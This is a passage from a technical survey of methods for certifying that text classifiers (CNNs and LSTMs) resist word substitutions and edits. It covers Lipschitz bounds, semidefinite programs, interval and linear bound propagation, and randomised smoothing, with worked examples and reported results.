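The second row is what a growth bound matrix gives when the verifier multiplies it by the absolute weights of the final layer.

### Products of layer norms

The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Multiplying the norms of all the layers gives a Lipschitz constant for the network if no activation function has a slope above 1. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this the trivial bound.

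In the example, the first layer has norm 1.41 and the second has norm 10.05. The first layer shrinks the signal to the second ReLU by a factor of ten and the final layer enlarges it again, but the product of the norms includes only the enlargement. Each norm measures how much a layer stretches its input in the direction it stretches most, and the output of one layer need not point in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

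The product takes very little compute, and a training procedure can differentiate and reduce it. The two-row LSTM bound of Yoshihara and colleagues is of the same kind, since it also multiplies norms from one word to the next.

### Recursive bounds on each derivative

The closest relative of the growth bound matrix is RecurJac, an algorithm from Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*. It computes a lower limit $L_{ij}$ and an upper limit $U_{ij}$ for every derivative of a feed-forward network, over a ball around one input. The entries

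$$
M_{ij}=\max(|L_{ij}|,|U_{ij}|)
$$

then form a growth bound matrix for that ball. Bouri and Saoud finish their LSTM calculation with the same step. The difference lies in how long RecurJac keeps the signs.

The algorithm first uses linear relaxation to bound the input to every neuron, and from these bounds it finds a range for every slope. It then works backwards from the output. For the last two layers of weights, each derivative is a sum of terms, each a weight times a slope times a weight. The two weights fix the sign of each term, so the algorithm gets the upper limit by using the largest slope in the positive terms and the smallest slope in the negative ones. In the example, this gives the ranges 0 to 2 and $-1$ to 1, so $M=(2,1)$, which has length 2.24.

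An older algorithm, Fast-Lip, applies this idea layer by layer to ReLU networks and carries only the ranges forward, so the uncertainty grows with depth. Suppose two derivatives in a later layer are $2-s$ and $1+s$, where $s$ is an unknown slope between 0 and 1. Each ranges from 1 to 2, so adding the ranges gives 2 to 4, although the sum is always 3. RecurJac recovers some of these cancellations. When the sign of a later derivative is known, it determines which end of the neuron's slope range is the worst case. RecurJac then fixes the slope at that end, merges the two neighbouring weight matrices into one, and continues with a network one layer shorter.

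Zhang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on handwritten-digit classifiers, measuring the largest change per pixel that each algorithm could certify. They averaged the results over 100 images, using the class with the second-highest score as the rival class.

| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | ordinary | 0.0180 | 0.0226 |
| 3 layers | on attacked images | 0.0964 | 0.1157 |
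| 4 layers | ordinary | 0.0160 | 0.0210 |
| 4 layers | on attacked images | 0.0423 | 0.0735 |

The gain is between 20% and 31% in three rows and 74% in the last. In separate tests of the Lipschitz constants on deeper networks, RecurJac's values in small regions were sometimes several orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's. Even its global values were orders of magnitude below the norm product. For a ten-layer network, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds to compute one local constant on a single core, compared with 2.4 seconds for the non-recursive method. Two versions that work forwards from the input took one hour and five hours. A text classifier has at most a few outputs and up to 153,600 input coordinates, so the backward version is the natural choice.

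How much would a text CNN gain? RecurJac accepts any layer that applies weights and then a function of one number with a bounded, non-negative slope. A convolution fits this description. Max-pooling fits after a rewriting,

$$
\max(h_1,h_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_2),
$$

but reducing the 508 windows of a 512-word review to one value takes nine rounds of it. Apart from these added layers, a CNN with one convolution has only two layers of weights, and for two ReLU layers RecurJac and Fast-Lip coincide. The recursion therefore has little to work on, and most of any gain over the growth bound matrix would have to come from signs and local slopes.

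An LSTM does not fit at all. Its output gate multiplies one varying number by another, and RecurJac has no rule for such products.

### Restricting the slopes to one neighbourhood

Narrowing the domain helps every method that uses slopes. Within a distance of 0.5 from the point (1, 2), the input to the second ReLU in the example stays negative, so the neuron outputs zero. The gradient is then exactly (1, 1), with length 1.41. The norm product is still 14.2 because it doesn't use slopes.

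The margin $\tanh(x+0.2)-\tanh(x)+0.1$ from the discussion of curvature shows how much this can matter. At $x=0$ the margin is 0.297, and $x$ may move by 0.3. If we keep the signs of the two tanh terms but use only global limits on their slopes, the margin's slope lies between $-1$ and 1. The margin could then fall by 0.300, so the certificate just fails. On the actual interval, the slope of $\tanh(x+0.2)$ lies between 0.786 and 1, and the slope of $\tanh(x)$ lies between 0.915 and 1. The margin's slope therefore lies between $-0.214$ and 0.085, and the margin can fall by at most 0.064. This bound is tighter than the curvature bound of 0.081 and needs no second derivatives.

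Zhang and colleagues narrow the domain further by splitting the ball into shells. As in the combined slope-and-curvature bound, they integrate the slope limit along the path. If $L(t)$ is the Lipschitz constant within distance $t$ of the input,

$$
|f(x')-f(x)|\le\int_0^R L(t)\,dt .
$$

In the earlier example of tanh at an input of 2, using two shells lowers the local first-order bound from 0.090 to 0.074, and the full integral gives the exact value, 0.059. The paper's experiments use 30 shells, and each shell needs its own run of the algorithm.

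### Semidefinite programs

Semidefinite programs address the third cause of looseness because they bound all the layers together. They use a property of single neurons. When the input to a ReLU changes by $u$, its output changes in the same direction by some $d$ no larger in magnitude than $u$, so $d(u-d)\ge0$. The same holds for tanh and the sigmoid.

In the example, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the changes in $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes in the two terms of $f$. Expanding the squares confirms that

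$$
4\|\Delta x\|^2-(\Delta f)^2 = 4d_1(u_1-d_1)+4d_2(u_2-d_2)+2(u_1-d_1)^2+2(u_2-d_2)^2+(d_1-d_2)^2 .
$$

Nothing on the right can be negative. Hence $|\Delta f|\le2\|\Delta x\|$, which proves the exact constant in one line.

Fazlyab and colleagues automated the search for such proofs in 2019 with a method called LipSDP. It gives every neuron a non-negative multiplier (both are 4 above) and looks for the smallest $\gamma$ such that

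$$
\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta y\|^2-\sum_i\lambda_i\,d_i(u_i-d_i)\;\ge\;0
$$

for all values of $\Delta x$ and $d$. The Lipschitz constant is then at most $\sqrt\gamma$. The condition says that a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue, and the matrix depends linearly on $\gamma$ and the multipliers. Solvers for semidefinite programs can therefore find the best choice without getting stuck at a false optimum.

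The result can still exceed the true constant, because the inequality must hold even for combinations of $d$ that the network never produces. Adding more constraints on the neurons excludes some of these combinations. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) adds constraints that link neurons with the same activation function, which lower the bound from 1.2528 to 1.1817 on a small two-layer network.

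*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative polynomial-time method, but reports severe scaling problems on deep and wide networks. A text CNN is shallow but very wide. With the 384 filters counted earlier, a 512-word review produces 195,456 window outputs on top of its input coordinates, so the matrix would have about 349,000 rows even before pooling. A general solver could not handle a matrix that large, though a specialised one might, because most of the entries are zero and many of the others repeat.

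LipSDP also returns a single constant for Euclidean distance. If each of $N$ words moves by at most 0.5, the whole input moves by at most $0.5\sqrt N$, or 2.24 for 20 words. This bound grows slowly with length, but unlike the growth bound matrix, the single constant doesn't distinguish between words.

### A semidefinite bound for recurrent networks

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, extended LipSDP to recurrent networks under the name RNN-SDP. Their networks update the state by

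$$
h_t=\tanh(W_hh_{t-1}+W_xx_t+b)
$$

and have no gates. The method writes out $N$ steps as a feed-forward network with $N$ layers that share their weights, then bounds the last output in one semidefinite program. The inputs to this network include the initial state, because in control applications an error there matters too. Bounding the output at every step takes $N$ programs, one for each length.

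They tested it on 100 networks trained to predict water levels in a simulated system of three tanks. Training penalised recurrent matrices with norm above 1 and stopped only once the norm was below 1, so all the networks contract. For comparison, they computed two lower bounds, one from ten million random pairs of inputs and one from gradient ascent with five restarts.

For sequences of length 1, the certified constant was less than 1% above the best value that gradient ascent found. The gap widened with length and levelled off at about 30%. Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the gap to the bound rather than the search, which is plausible but unproven, since five restarts may miss the worst pair. Random pairs gave lower values than gradient ascent at every length, and the difference grew with length. Random sampling alone would therefore have greatly overstated either the looseness of the bound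 or the safety of the network.

They also tried local slopes, which lowered the bound by only 1.1% on average. That result is weak evidence about text, because their "local" domain was the entire normalised input range from $-1$ to 1, which includes the steepest part of tanh. The boxes around one sentence can be much narrower.

The paper gives neither run times nor the size of the hidden state, so it is hard to judge how much computation the method would need on text. The matrix has one row for each input coordinate and each state coordinate at every step. With 300 numbers per word, 64 hidden units and 256 words, it would have 93,248 rows.

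RNN-SDP does not cover LSTM gates because the inequality $d(u-d)\ge0$ describes a function of one number, while an LSTM multiplies the forget gate by the old cell state and the output gate by $\tanh(c_t)$. An extension to LSTMs would need further constraints for these products, as well as the earlier cap on the cell state.

### Lipschitz constants over strings

These methods all require an input with a fixed number of coordinates, so they cannot handle an inserted or deleted character. LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, replaces distance between vectors with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. A Lipschitz constant $G$ for the margin then limits how much each edit can change the margin. If the margin over a rival label is $m$, fewer than $m/G$ edits cannot change the prediction to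 that rival.

To compute $G$, LipsLev needs a distance that also works inside the network, where characters have become vectors. It uses one that aligns two sequences as cheaply as possible. Pairing two vectors costs the length of their difference, and leaving a vector unpaired costs its own length. The bound then follows the layers:

1. One edit changes the sequence of character vectors by at most $M(E)$, which is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
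2. Each vector enters one window at every place in the filter. A convolution therefore enlarges the distance by at most $M(K)=\sum_i\|K_i\|$, where $K_i$ holds the weights for place $i$.
3. ReLU and the sum over all positions enlarge nothing.
4. The final layer multiplies the result by the length of the weight difference between the two classes.

This makes $G$ a norm product:

$$
G=\|a_y-a_r\|\;M(K)\;M(E),
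$$

with one factor $M(K)$ for each convolution. (The formula allows several norms. The norm for the final weights is the dual of the one used in the other layers.) The verifier computes $G$ once, and certifying a text then takes a single run of the network.

The experiments use character-level CNNs with one convolutional layer, 100 filters, and windows of 5 or 10 characters. These networks sum the window outputs, whereas those in the growth-bound papers take the maximum. The same argument should extend to max-pooling after ReLU, because a maximum changes by no more than the sum of the changes to its terms, and an unpaired window counts as zero.

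Multiplying norms gives a loose bound, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues train the network to suit the bound by dividing each layer by its Lipschitz constant. The next table gives percentages of the first 1,000 test texts (50 for Fake-News), averaged over three training runs. For each dataset, it uses the norm with the highest LipsLev result at one edit.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Exactly safe, 1 edit | Interval method, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits | Under attack, 2 edits |
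|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 | 46.47 |
| SST-2 (film opinions) | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 | 26.11 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 | 79.33 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 5.90 | 59.77 |

LipsLev certifies nearly all the safe texts in Fake-News but fewer than half of those in SST-2 and IMDB. The interval method runs the network's first layers on every possible edit, then propagates ranges through the rest of the network. It is much tighter on IMDB, but it takes longer than the exhaustive check and gives less information.

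LipsLev's main advantage is speed. It takes about 0.01 seconds per text on AG-News, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check, and 0.014 seconds on Fake-News, compared with 979. The paper claims a speed-up of four to seven orders of magnitude, but its main results imply factors between about 900 and 140,000, or three to five orders.

Dividing each layer by its Lipschitz constant lowers accuracy. On held-out SST-2 sentences, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% accuracy, with Lipschitz constants from 129 to 2,850 and no certificates. Dividing the layers gave 63% to 67% accuracy and certified 7% to 11% of the sentences. A classifier that always gives the same answer would reach a certified accuracy of 55.7% on this data.

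Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because this network adds evidence over all positions. A long text can therefore build up a large margin, while one edit still affects only a few windows. With synonym substitution, the edit budget usually grows with the text because every word may change.

Edit distance therefore describes a different threat from a substitution set. The replacement that flipped the film review in the opening example, "found" to "discovered", takes eight edits. A certificate for two edits covers typing errors and single-letter tricks, but it does not cover that replacement.

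### Why exact constants are out of reach

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, credits Virmaux and Scaman with proving that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. No known polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The review also credits Jordan and Dimakis with showing that even a good approximation cannot be computed in polynomial time if the exponential time hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is the widely held conjecture that a standard logic puzzle takes exponential time in the worst case.

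Computing a Lipschitz constant exactly is hard even for small networks. Each ReLU is on or off, so 384 neurons allow up to $2^{384}$ patterns, each with its own gradient. With one hidden layer, finding the largest sum of absolute derivatives is equivalent to Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Exact methods such as branch and bound exist, but their running time can grow exponentially.

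For a text CNN, the Lipschitz constant of a single pooled feature is easy to find, since it is the weight sum of one window. The margin's constant is harder to compute because the margin combines hundreds of features with positive and negative weights. The hardness results are worst-case, so a particular trained CNN may be easier. The proofs cover ReLU networks and do not settle the question for LSTMs, where the more immediate obstacles are the gate products and the looseness that builds up with sentence length.

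Normalisation raises a different problem, because the true Lipschitz constant can be very large. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) study batch normalisation, which rescales each feature according to its values across a batch of inputs. They prove that the constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers, even if every weight matrix only rotates its input and the network has no other nonlinearity.

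This happens because normalisation enlarges small differences. Suppose two features have almost the same values across the batch. A rotation can turn them into a large sum and a small difference, and normalisation then stretches the difference to the same scale as the sum. If every layer enlarged the difference by a factor of 1.5, twenty layers would enlarge it about 3,300 times. If the two features match exactly, the difference is zero and nothing grows, so two batches that start almost identical can end far apart. The paper also shows that such a network, with a linear final layer, can have a comfortable margin on one input and still misclassify another input exponentially close to it.

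Random nearby pairs showed no such growth in their experiments, so anyone who used random pairs to measure how loose the bound is would mistake a real instability for looseness.

This result does not apply to the LSTM and CNN classifiers in the growth-bound papers, because their equations contain no normalisation layer and the CNNs have only one convolution. The theorem also treats the whole batch as the input, whereas a trained network normally applies batch normalisation with fixed statistics. Each feature is then scaled by a fixed amount, which a verifier can absorb into the weights. Normalisation inside a recurrent step would need more caution, because the number of layers would then equal the number of words.

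### The comparison that is missing

The papers on these methods do not show how a growth bound matrix compares with them on text. Zhang and colleagues tested RecurJac on images, and Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested RNN-SDP on water tanks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested LipsLev on text but compared it with the interval method and exhaustive search.

A fair test would use one trained text CNN and one substitution set. For each sentence, it would compare the upper bounds that different methods give on the fall in the margin: the growth bound matrix, the window-wise bound, signed derivative ranges with local slopes, and, if the network is small enough, a semidefinite program. It would also report the largest fall that a strong search finds and the time each method takes. For short sentences with two or three replaceable words, an exhaustive check would show whether a gap between the bound and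 the search result comes from a loose bound or a weak search. Testing an LSTM would first require a bound that covers the whole sentence, such as the two-line recursion over cells.

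## Certifying the same models by propagating bounds

A verifier can also bound the network's values directly, without using derivatives. For one sentence and its substitution set, it computes which values each neuron can take, layer by layer, until it has a lower bound on every margin. These bounds hold only for that sentence and its substitution set.

### Intervals through one layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. If $x$ lies in a box with centre $m$ and half-widths $r$, the weighted sum $a\cdot x+b$ lies in an interval with centre $a\cdot m+b$ and half-width $|a|\cdot r$. For sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and max-pooling, applying the function to the lower and upper input bounds gives the output bounds, as with the LSTM gate ranges earlier.

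In the earlier example with four words and one filter, every coordinate can move by 0.1. The three windows have values 0.26, 0.48 and 0.19, and each can change by up to 0.12, so their ranges are 0.14 to 0.38, 0.36 to 0.60 and 0.07 to 0.31. Max-pooling takes the largest lower end and the largest upper end, so the pooled value $z$ lies between 0.36 and 0.60. The margin $2z-0.46$ then lies between 0.26 and 0.74, and the sentence is certified because the margin stays positive. The window-wise bound gave the same lower limit, while the growth bound matrix failed to certify the sentence.

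An LSTM also multiplies pairs of varying numbers. Jia and colleagues bound each product using the fact that its extremes over two intervals are always among the four products of their end points. For the one-unit LSTM cell from the earlier table of gate ranges, IBP puts the new hidden state between 0.05 and 0.49, while the exact range is 0.09 to 0.48. For the same cell and domain, the growth bound matrix gives an upper bound of 0.74 on the difference between two hidden states, almost twice the true maximum of 0.39.

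IBP's bounds can be loose because it does not track how neurons depend on each other. For the earlier margin $\tanh(x+0.2)-\tanh(x)+0.1$, with $x$ between $-0.3$ and 0.3, it bounds the two tanh terms separately and gives a lower limit of $-0.291$, but the true minimum is 0.271.

### Training networks that intervals can certify

Two papers applied IBP to text in 2019, and both found that it works well mainly on networks trained for it. Jia and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and IBP's upper bound on the worst-case loss. They enlarge the boxes gradually during training. Starting with full-size boxes lowered their CNN's certified accuracy by 5 points.

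They also pass each word vector through a learned layer before drawing the box, so training can arrange the vectors to make a box fit each group of substitutes more closely. Without this layer, no CNN they trained certified more than 52.2% of the development reviews. A comparison that runs IBP on fixed, untransformed vectors would therefore understate what it can do.

On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the certified accuracy of their bidirectional LSTM was 63.0%, compared with 74.2% for the CNN. They suggest that bounds loosen along the LSTM's long chain of computations. But a genetic attack, which repeatedly mutates and recombines altered sentences, reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 64.7%, so a perfect verifier could have certified at most another 1.7% of the reviews. Loose bounds may still have made the LSTM harder to train.

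Training with the IBP objective lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The CNN reached only 86% on its training data, which suggests that the objective limits what the network can learn. Each training epoch also took two to four times as long as usual. After training, computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over 3 hours.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limit the number of changes instead of letting every word change. A box around each word would include sentences that exceed this limit, so they use a simplex. Its corners are the original sentence $x$ and, for each copy $p$ with one change, the point $x+\delta(p-x)$, which scales that change by the maximum number of changes, $\delta$. The simplex contains every allowed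 sentence, because a sentence with exactly $\delta$ changes is the average of $\delta$ such points, and a sentence with fewer changes includes $x$ itself in the average.

The verifier passes each corner through the first layer, takes the smallest and largest results for each neuron, and uses ordinary intervals from there on. If one replacement can change a window's sum by at most 0.1, the simplex gives a limit of 0.3 for a budget of three, while boxes around all five words of the window give 0.5. With a budget of six, the simplex gives 0.6, so the box is tighter. A verifier can compute both limits and use the smaller.

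After the first layer, the intervals no longer reflect the budget. One replacement in a 200-word text affects at most 5 of the 196 five-word windows, but the intervals allow all 196 to change at once. In a network that averages the windows, this overstates the effect of the replacement by a factor of 39.

Huang and colleagues tested shallow CNNs on short film reviews (SST) and news topics (AG News). The sets of allowed changes were small enough to check exhaustively, so the last column below is exact. HotFlip is an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements.

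| Data and budget | Training | Accuracy (%) | Under HotFlip (%) | Correct on every allowed text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typos | ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| SST, 3 typos | on attacked texts | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| SST, 3 typos | IBP | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| SST, 3 synonyms | ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| SST, 3 synonyms | on attacked texts | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| SST, 3 synonyms | IBP | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
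| AG News, 2 typos | ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| AG News, 2 typos | on attacked texts | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AG News, 2 typos | IBP | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

For the typo model trained on attacked texts, the HotFlip attack overstates robustness by 49 points. It missed, for example, a change from "seen" to "sern" that turned the model's prediction from negative to positive. The gap is much smaller for synonyms, where a text has at most 5,136 allowed variants, compared with over 1.4 million for three typos.

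IBP can prove only part of the robustness that the exhaustive check establishes. Huang and colleagues found IBP's bounds very loose on networks not trained for it. Counter-fitted word vectors, which bring synonyms closer together, increased the certified share by up to 33.2 percentage points for an ordinarily trained network.

### Lines in place of intervals

Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence that IBP discards. The verifier encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines over the range that the neuron's input can take. To find a lower bound on the margin, it replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the previous layer, so the verifier can repeat the step until it reaches the word vectors. The worst case then splits into one choice per word,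 as it does for the gradient term of the curvature certificate.

For the two-tanh margin above, suitable lines are

$$
\tanh(x+0.2)\ge0.936x+0.181,\qquad \tanh(x)\le0.971x+0.004 .
$$

The slopes nearly cancel on subtraction, and the margin is at least 0.267. The same example appeared in the discussions of curvature and local slopes, so the methods can be compared directly:

| Method | Lower limit on the margin |
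|---|---|
| IBP | −0.291 |
| Curvature bound | 0.216 |
| Local signed slopes | 0.233 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.267 |
| True minimum | 0.271 |

*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) applies linear relaxation to convolutional networks. It keeps the bounds in the form of convolutions as it works backwards, which avoids expanding each filter into a huge matrix of mostly zeros. For an image with sides of $r$ pixels, the running time then grows with $r^2$ instead of $r^6$.

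Max-pooling needs a linear upper bound of its own. If window $i$ has value $h_i$ between $l_i$ and $u_i$, CNN-Cert uses

$$
\max_i h_i \;\le\; \gamma+\sum_i\frac{u_i-\gamma}{u_i-l_i}\,(h_i-l_i),
$$

where $\gamma$ lies between the largest $l_i$ and the smallest $u_i$. A verifier first removes any window that can never win. This bound loses most of its value on long texts. If $n$ windows all range from 0 to 1, it becomes $(n-1)/n$ plus the average of the windows. With the 508 windows of a 512-word review, it always lies between 0.998 and 1.998, so the constant 1 from IBP is almost always better.

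Boopathy and colleagues tested CNN-Cert only on image classifiers, with 10 images per network in most cases. For a four-layer digit classifier, CNN-Cert certified changes of up to 0.0491 per pixel, compared with 0.0406 for the older linear method Fast-Lin and 0.0002 for a product of layer norms. CNN-Cert took 2.3 seconds per image and Fast-Lin took 9.0. The norm product did better than CNN-Cert on one network with batch normalisation, where it certified a Euclidean distance of 0.302, compared with 0.033 for CNN-Cert.

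Pooling weakened the certificates. A network with max-pooling had a certified distance of 0.0120 per pixel, while the attack needed a distance of 0.1705. For a similar network without pooling, these distances were 0.0273 and 0.1240. The pooled network withstood larger attacks despite its smaller certificates, so the relaxation of max-pooling probably accounts for much of the gap between its certified and attack distances.

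The same experiments included CLEVER, which estimates a local Lipschitz constant without proving it. Such estimates cannot replace a certificate. For one residual network, CLEVER's mean estimate of the distance to the nearest misclassified image was 0.705, but the attack succeeded at a mean distance of 0.289.

### Planes for the gates of an LSTM

An LSTM's gate products depend on two varying quantities, so a verifier has to enclose each product between two planes. Suppose the forget gate $f$ has midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.074, and the old cell state $c$ has midpoint 0.6 and half-width 0.1. These are the ranges in the one-unit cell above. Then

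$$
fc = 0.6f+0.5c-0.3+(f-0.5)(c-0.6),
$$

and the last term is at most $0.074\times0.1=0.0074$ in size. The interval for the product has a half-width of 0.095. With planes, most of that uncertainty stays tied to $f$ and $c$, where it can still cancel against other terms.

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first verifier of this kind for LSTMs. It uses gradient descent to find planes that bound products such as $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, then substitutes them backwards through the time steps. The planes depend on the ranges of the gates, which depend on how far the input may move, so POPQORN repeats the calculation in a binary search for the largest distance it can certify.

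This search takes a lot of computation. On 16 graphics processors, 1,000 inputs took about 4 hours with 4 time steps (14 seconds per input) and a day with 14 time steps (86 seconds per input). These sequences are far shorter than a film review.

*Cert-RNN*, by Du, Ji and colleagues, uses fixed formulas for the planes. It represents the possible states as a zonotope, which is a central value plus a weighted sum of error terms that each range from $-1$ to 1. Two neurons affected by the same change share an error term, and a weighted sum preserves the relation between them exactly. Each nonlinear step adds a new error term for the space between its two planes.

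The following results are for images, which Du and colleagues feed in as sequences, and for film reviews (RT). The radius is the largest change in any coordinate that the verifier certifies when only one time step or word may change.

| Network | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1 step, 32 units | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 46.8 | 2.7 |
| LSTM, 4 steps, 32 units | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 551.7 | 29.2 |
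| LSTM, 7 steps, 32 units | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,522.8 | 91.0 |
| Recurrent network without gates, RT | 0.0091 | 0.0207 | 1,342.2 | 40.2 |
| LSTM, RT | | 0.0080 | | 2,464.2 |

The times are averages, but it is unclear whether each is for one input or the full sample of 1,000, so only the ratios are informative. Du and colleagues cite a speed-up of 23 times for the one-step LSTM, but the table gives 18. Cert-RNN was 11 to 21 times faster across all the LSTMs they compared.

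Du and colleagues measured their headline gain in tightness, a factor of 1.86, on a network without gates. For LSTMs, the gain is 11% to 29% with one or two steps and under 5% with four or seven. On the film reviews, the network without gates also had a much larger certified radius than the LSTM. They suspect that the errors from gate products accumulate over the words.

How a method bounds the product of a sigmoid and a tanh affects the radius it can certify. A simpler version of Cert-RNN bounds the sigmoid and tanh separately and then their product, which adds three errors where the full version adds one. For seven steps, the simpler version certifies a radius of 0.0031 and the full version 0.0056. Training with Cert-RNN's tighter bounds helps little, giving networks certified radii only 2% to 4% larger than training with IBP.

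POPQORN, CNN-Cert and Cert-RNN all compare the lowest score of the predicted class with the highest score of a rival. If both scores contain the same error term with weight 0.4, this comparison underestimates the smallest margin by 0.8, because the term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Bounding the margin directly would avoid this with almost no extra computation.

### Why a certified radius may cover no synonym

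The maximal safe radius of a text is the distance in embedding space to the nearest point that the network classifies differently. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020), La Malfa and colleagues adapted CNN-Cert and POPQORN to compute a lower bound on this radius and used a tree search over word substitutions to find an upper bound.

A radius is one number per text and needs no list of synonyms, but the certified region may be too small to contain a real substitute. Cert-RNN's mean radius for the film-review LSTM is 0.0080 per coordinate, with 100 coordinates per word. The farthest corner of that region is 0.08 from the original word in Euclidean distance. The growth-bound papers allow substitutes up to 0.5 away, more than six times as far.

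The gap widens when several words may change. Du and colleagues write that POPQORN cannot handle changes to all time steps, but Ko and colleagues derive POPQORN's bounds for that case. With Cert-RNN, allowing changes at all 14 steps reduces the mean radius of one network without gates from 0.0270 to 0.0127.

### Sharing work across edited strings

ARC, a 2021 verifier for LSTMs by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, can handle insertions and deletions as well as replacements. Its input includes rules for editing strings and a limit on how many times each rule can be applied. Goyal and colleagues list ARC with POPQORN and Cert-RNN among the certification methods for recurrent networks.

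ARC exploits the fact that many edited strings have the same beginning or differ only in where an earlier edit occurred. In simplified form, let $H_{i,j}$ be a box that contains every LSTM state reachable after $i$ original words and $j$ edits. For replacements,

$$
H_{i,j}=\text{smallest box containing }\ \mathrm{cell}(H_{i-1,j},w_i)\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{cell}(H_{i-1,j-1},s)\ \text{ for every substitute } s \text{ of } w_i .
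$$

A deletion adds $H_{i-1,j-1}$ unchanged, because the LSTM skips the word. Repeating a word runs the cell twice.

A 20-word sentence with 8 substitutes for each word and up to two replacements has 12,321 possible versions, and running the LSTM on each would take 246,420 cell updates. The recursion needs at most 380 interval updates, 19 per word. However, each box merges states from many strings and also contains states that no string produces. The errors from merging then pass through the remaining cells, as in ordinary IBP.

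### Splitting the cases that fail

When a relaxation is too loose, branch and bound splits the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. For the two-tanh margin, splitting the interval at $x=0$ is enough for IBP to certify it. IBP gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.0003 on the lower half and 0.006 on the upper half. Both bounds are positive, so together they certify the whole interval. With three equal parts, the lower bound is at least 0.1 on each.

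Splitting the word coordinates quickly becomes impractical, because halving 20 of them gives over a million boxes. Verifiers usually split the ranges of individual neurons instead. Splitting a ReLU's range at zero makes it linear on each part. Splitting a tanh neuron's range makes the curve straighter on each part, and halving one factor's range in a gate product halves the plane's error. The search continues on the parts that have no proof yet, and it stops if it finds a real counterexample in one of them.

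Shi and colleagues extended this approach beyond ReLU in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2025). Their method, GenBaB, handles sigmoid, tanh and products of two variables, so it covers the operations in an LSTM. It calculates good splitting points in advance and looks them up during the search. GenBaB is part of $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, a general verifier that also adjusts the slopes of its linear relaxations to tighten each bound. For new work, a general tool like this is a better starting point than POPQORN or Cert-RNN, which were built for a few specific architectures.

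Branch and bound can tighten bounds beyond what any single relaxation can achieve, but a long review has thousands of gate products to split. The method is more promising for short sentences, or for sentences whose margin falls just short of what a certificate requires.

### Certifying a vote over random copies

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with one that is easier to certify. The new classifier runs the original network on many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common answer. The certificate covers only this vote and does not establish anything about the original network's answer on a single text.

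RanMASK, introduced by Zeng and colleagues in 2021, hides a random selection of words in each copy. Suppose it keeps $k$ of $N$ words and an attacker replaces $d$ words. The attack has no effect on a copy in which all the replaced words are hidden. The share of copies that it can affect is therefore

$$
\Delta = 1-\binom{N-d}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k} .
$$

No class can gain or lose more than a fraction $\Delta$ of the votes. If the predicted class has a share above $\tfrac12+\Delta$, it still wins after any such attack. The replacements can be any words, so the certificate needs no synonym list.

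For a 200-word review with 20 words kept, the requirements are:

| Replaced words | Largest share affected | Vote share required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.53 | impossible |

This argument cannot certify seven replacements at that masking rate, even if the network is always right. Masking more words increases the maximum number of replacements it can certify, but leaves the network fewer words to classify from.

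The true vote share is unknown, so the verifier estimates it from samples. If all $n$ sampled copies give the same answer, $\alpha^{1/n}$ is a lower limit on the share, with error probability $\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.001$, the limit is 0.933 with 100 copies and 0.993 with 1,000. Certifying six replacements therefore takes several hundred runs of the network even in the best case, whereas IBP needs the equivalent of two. At this error probability, about one text in a thousand could also receive an invalid certificate.

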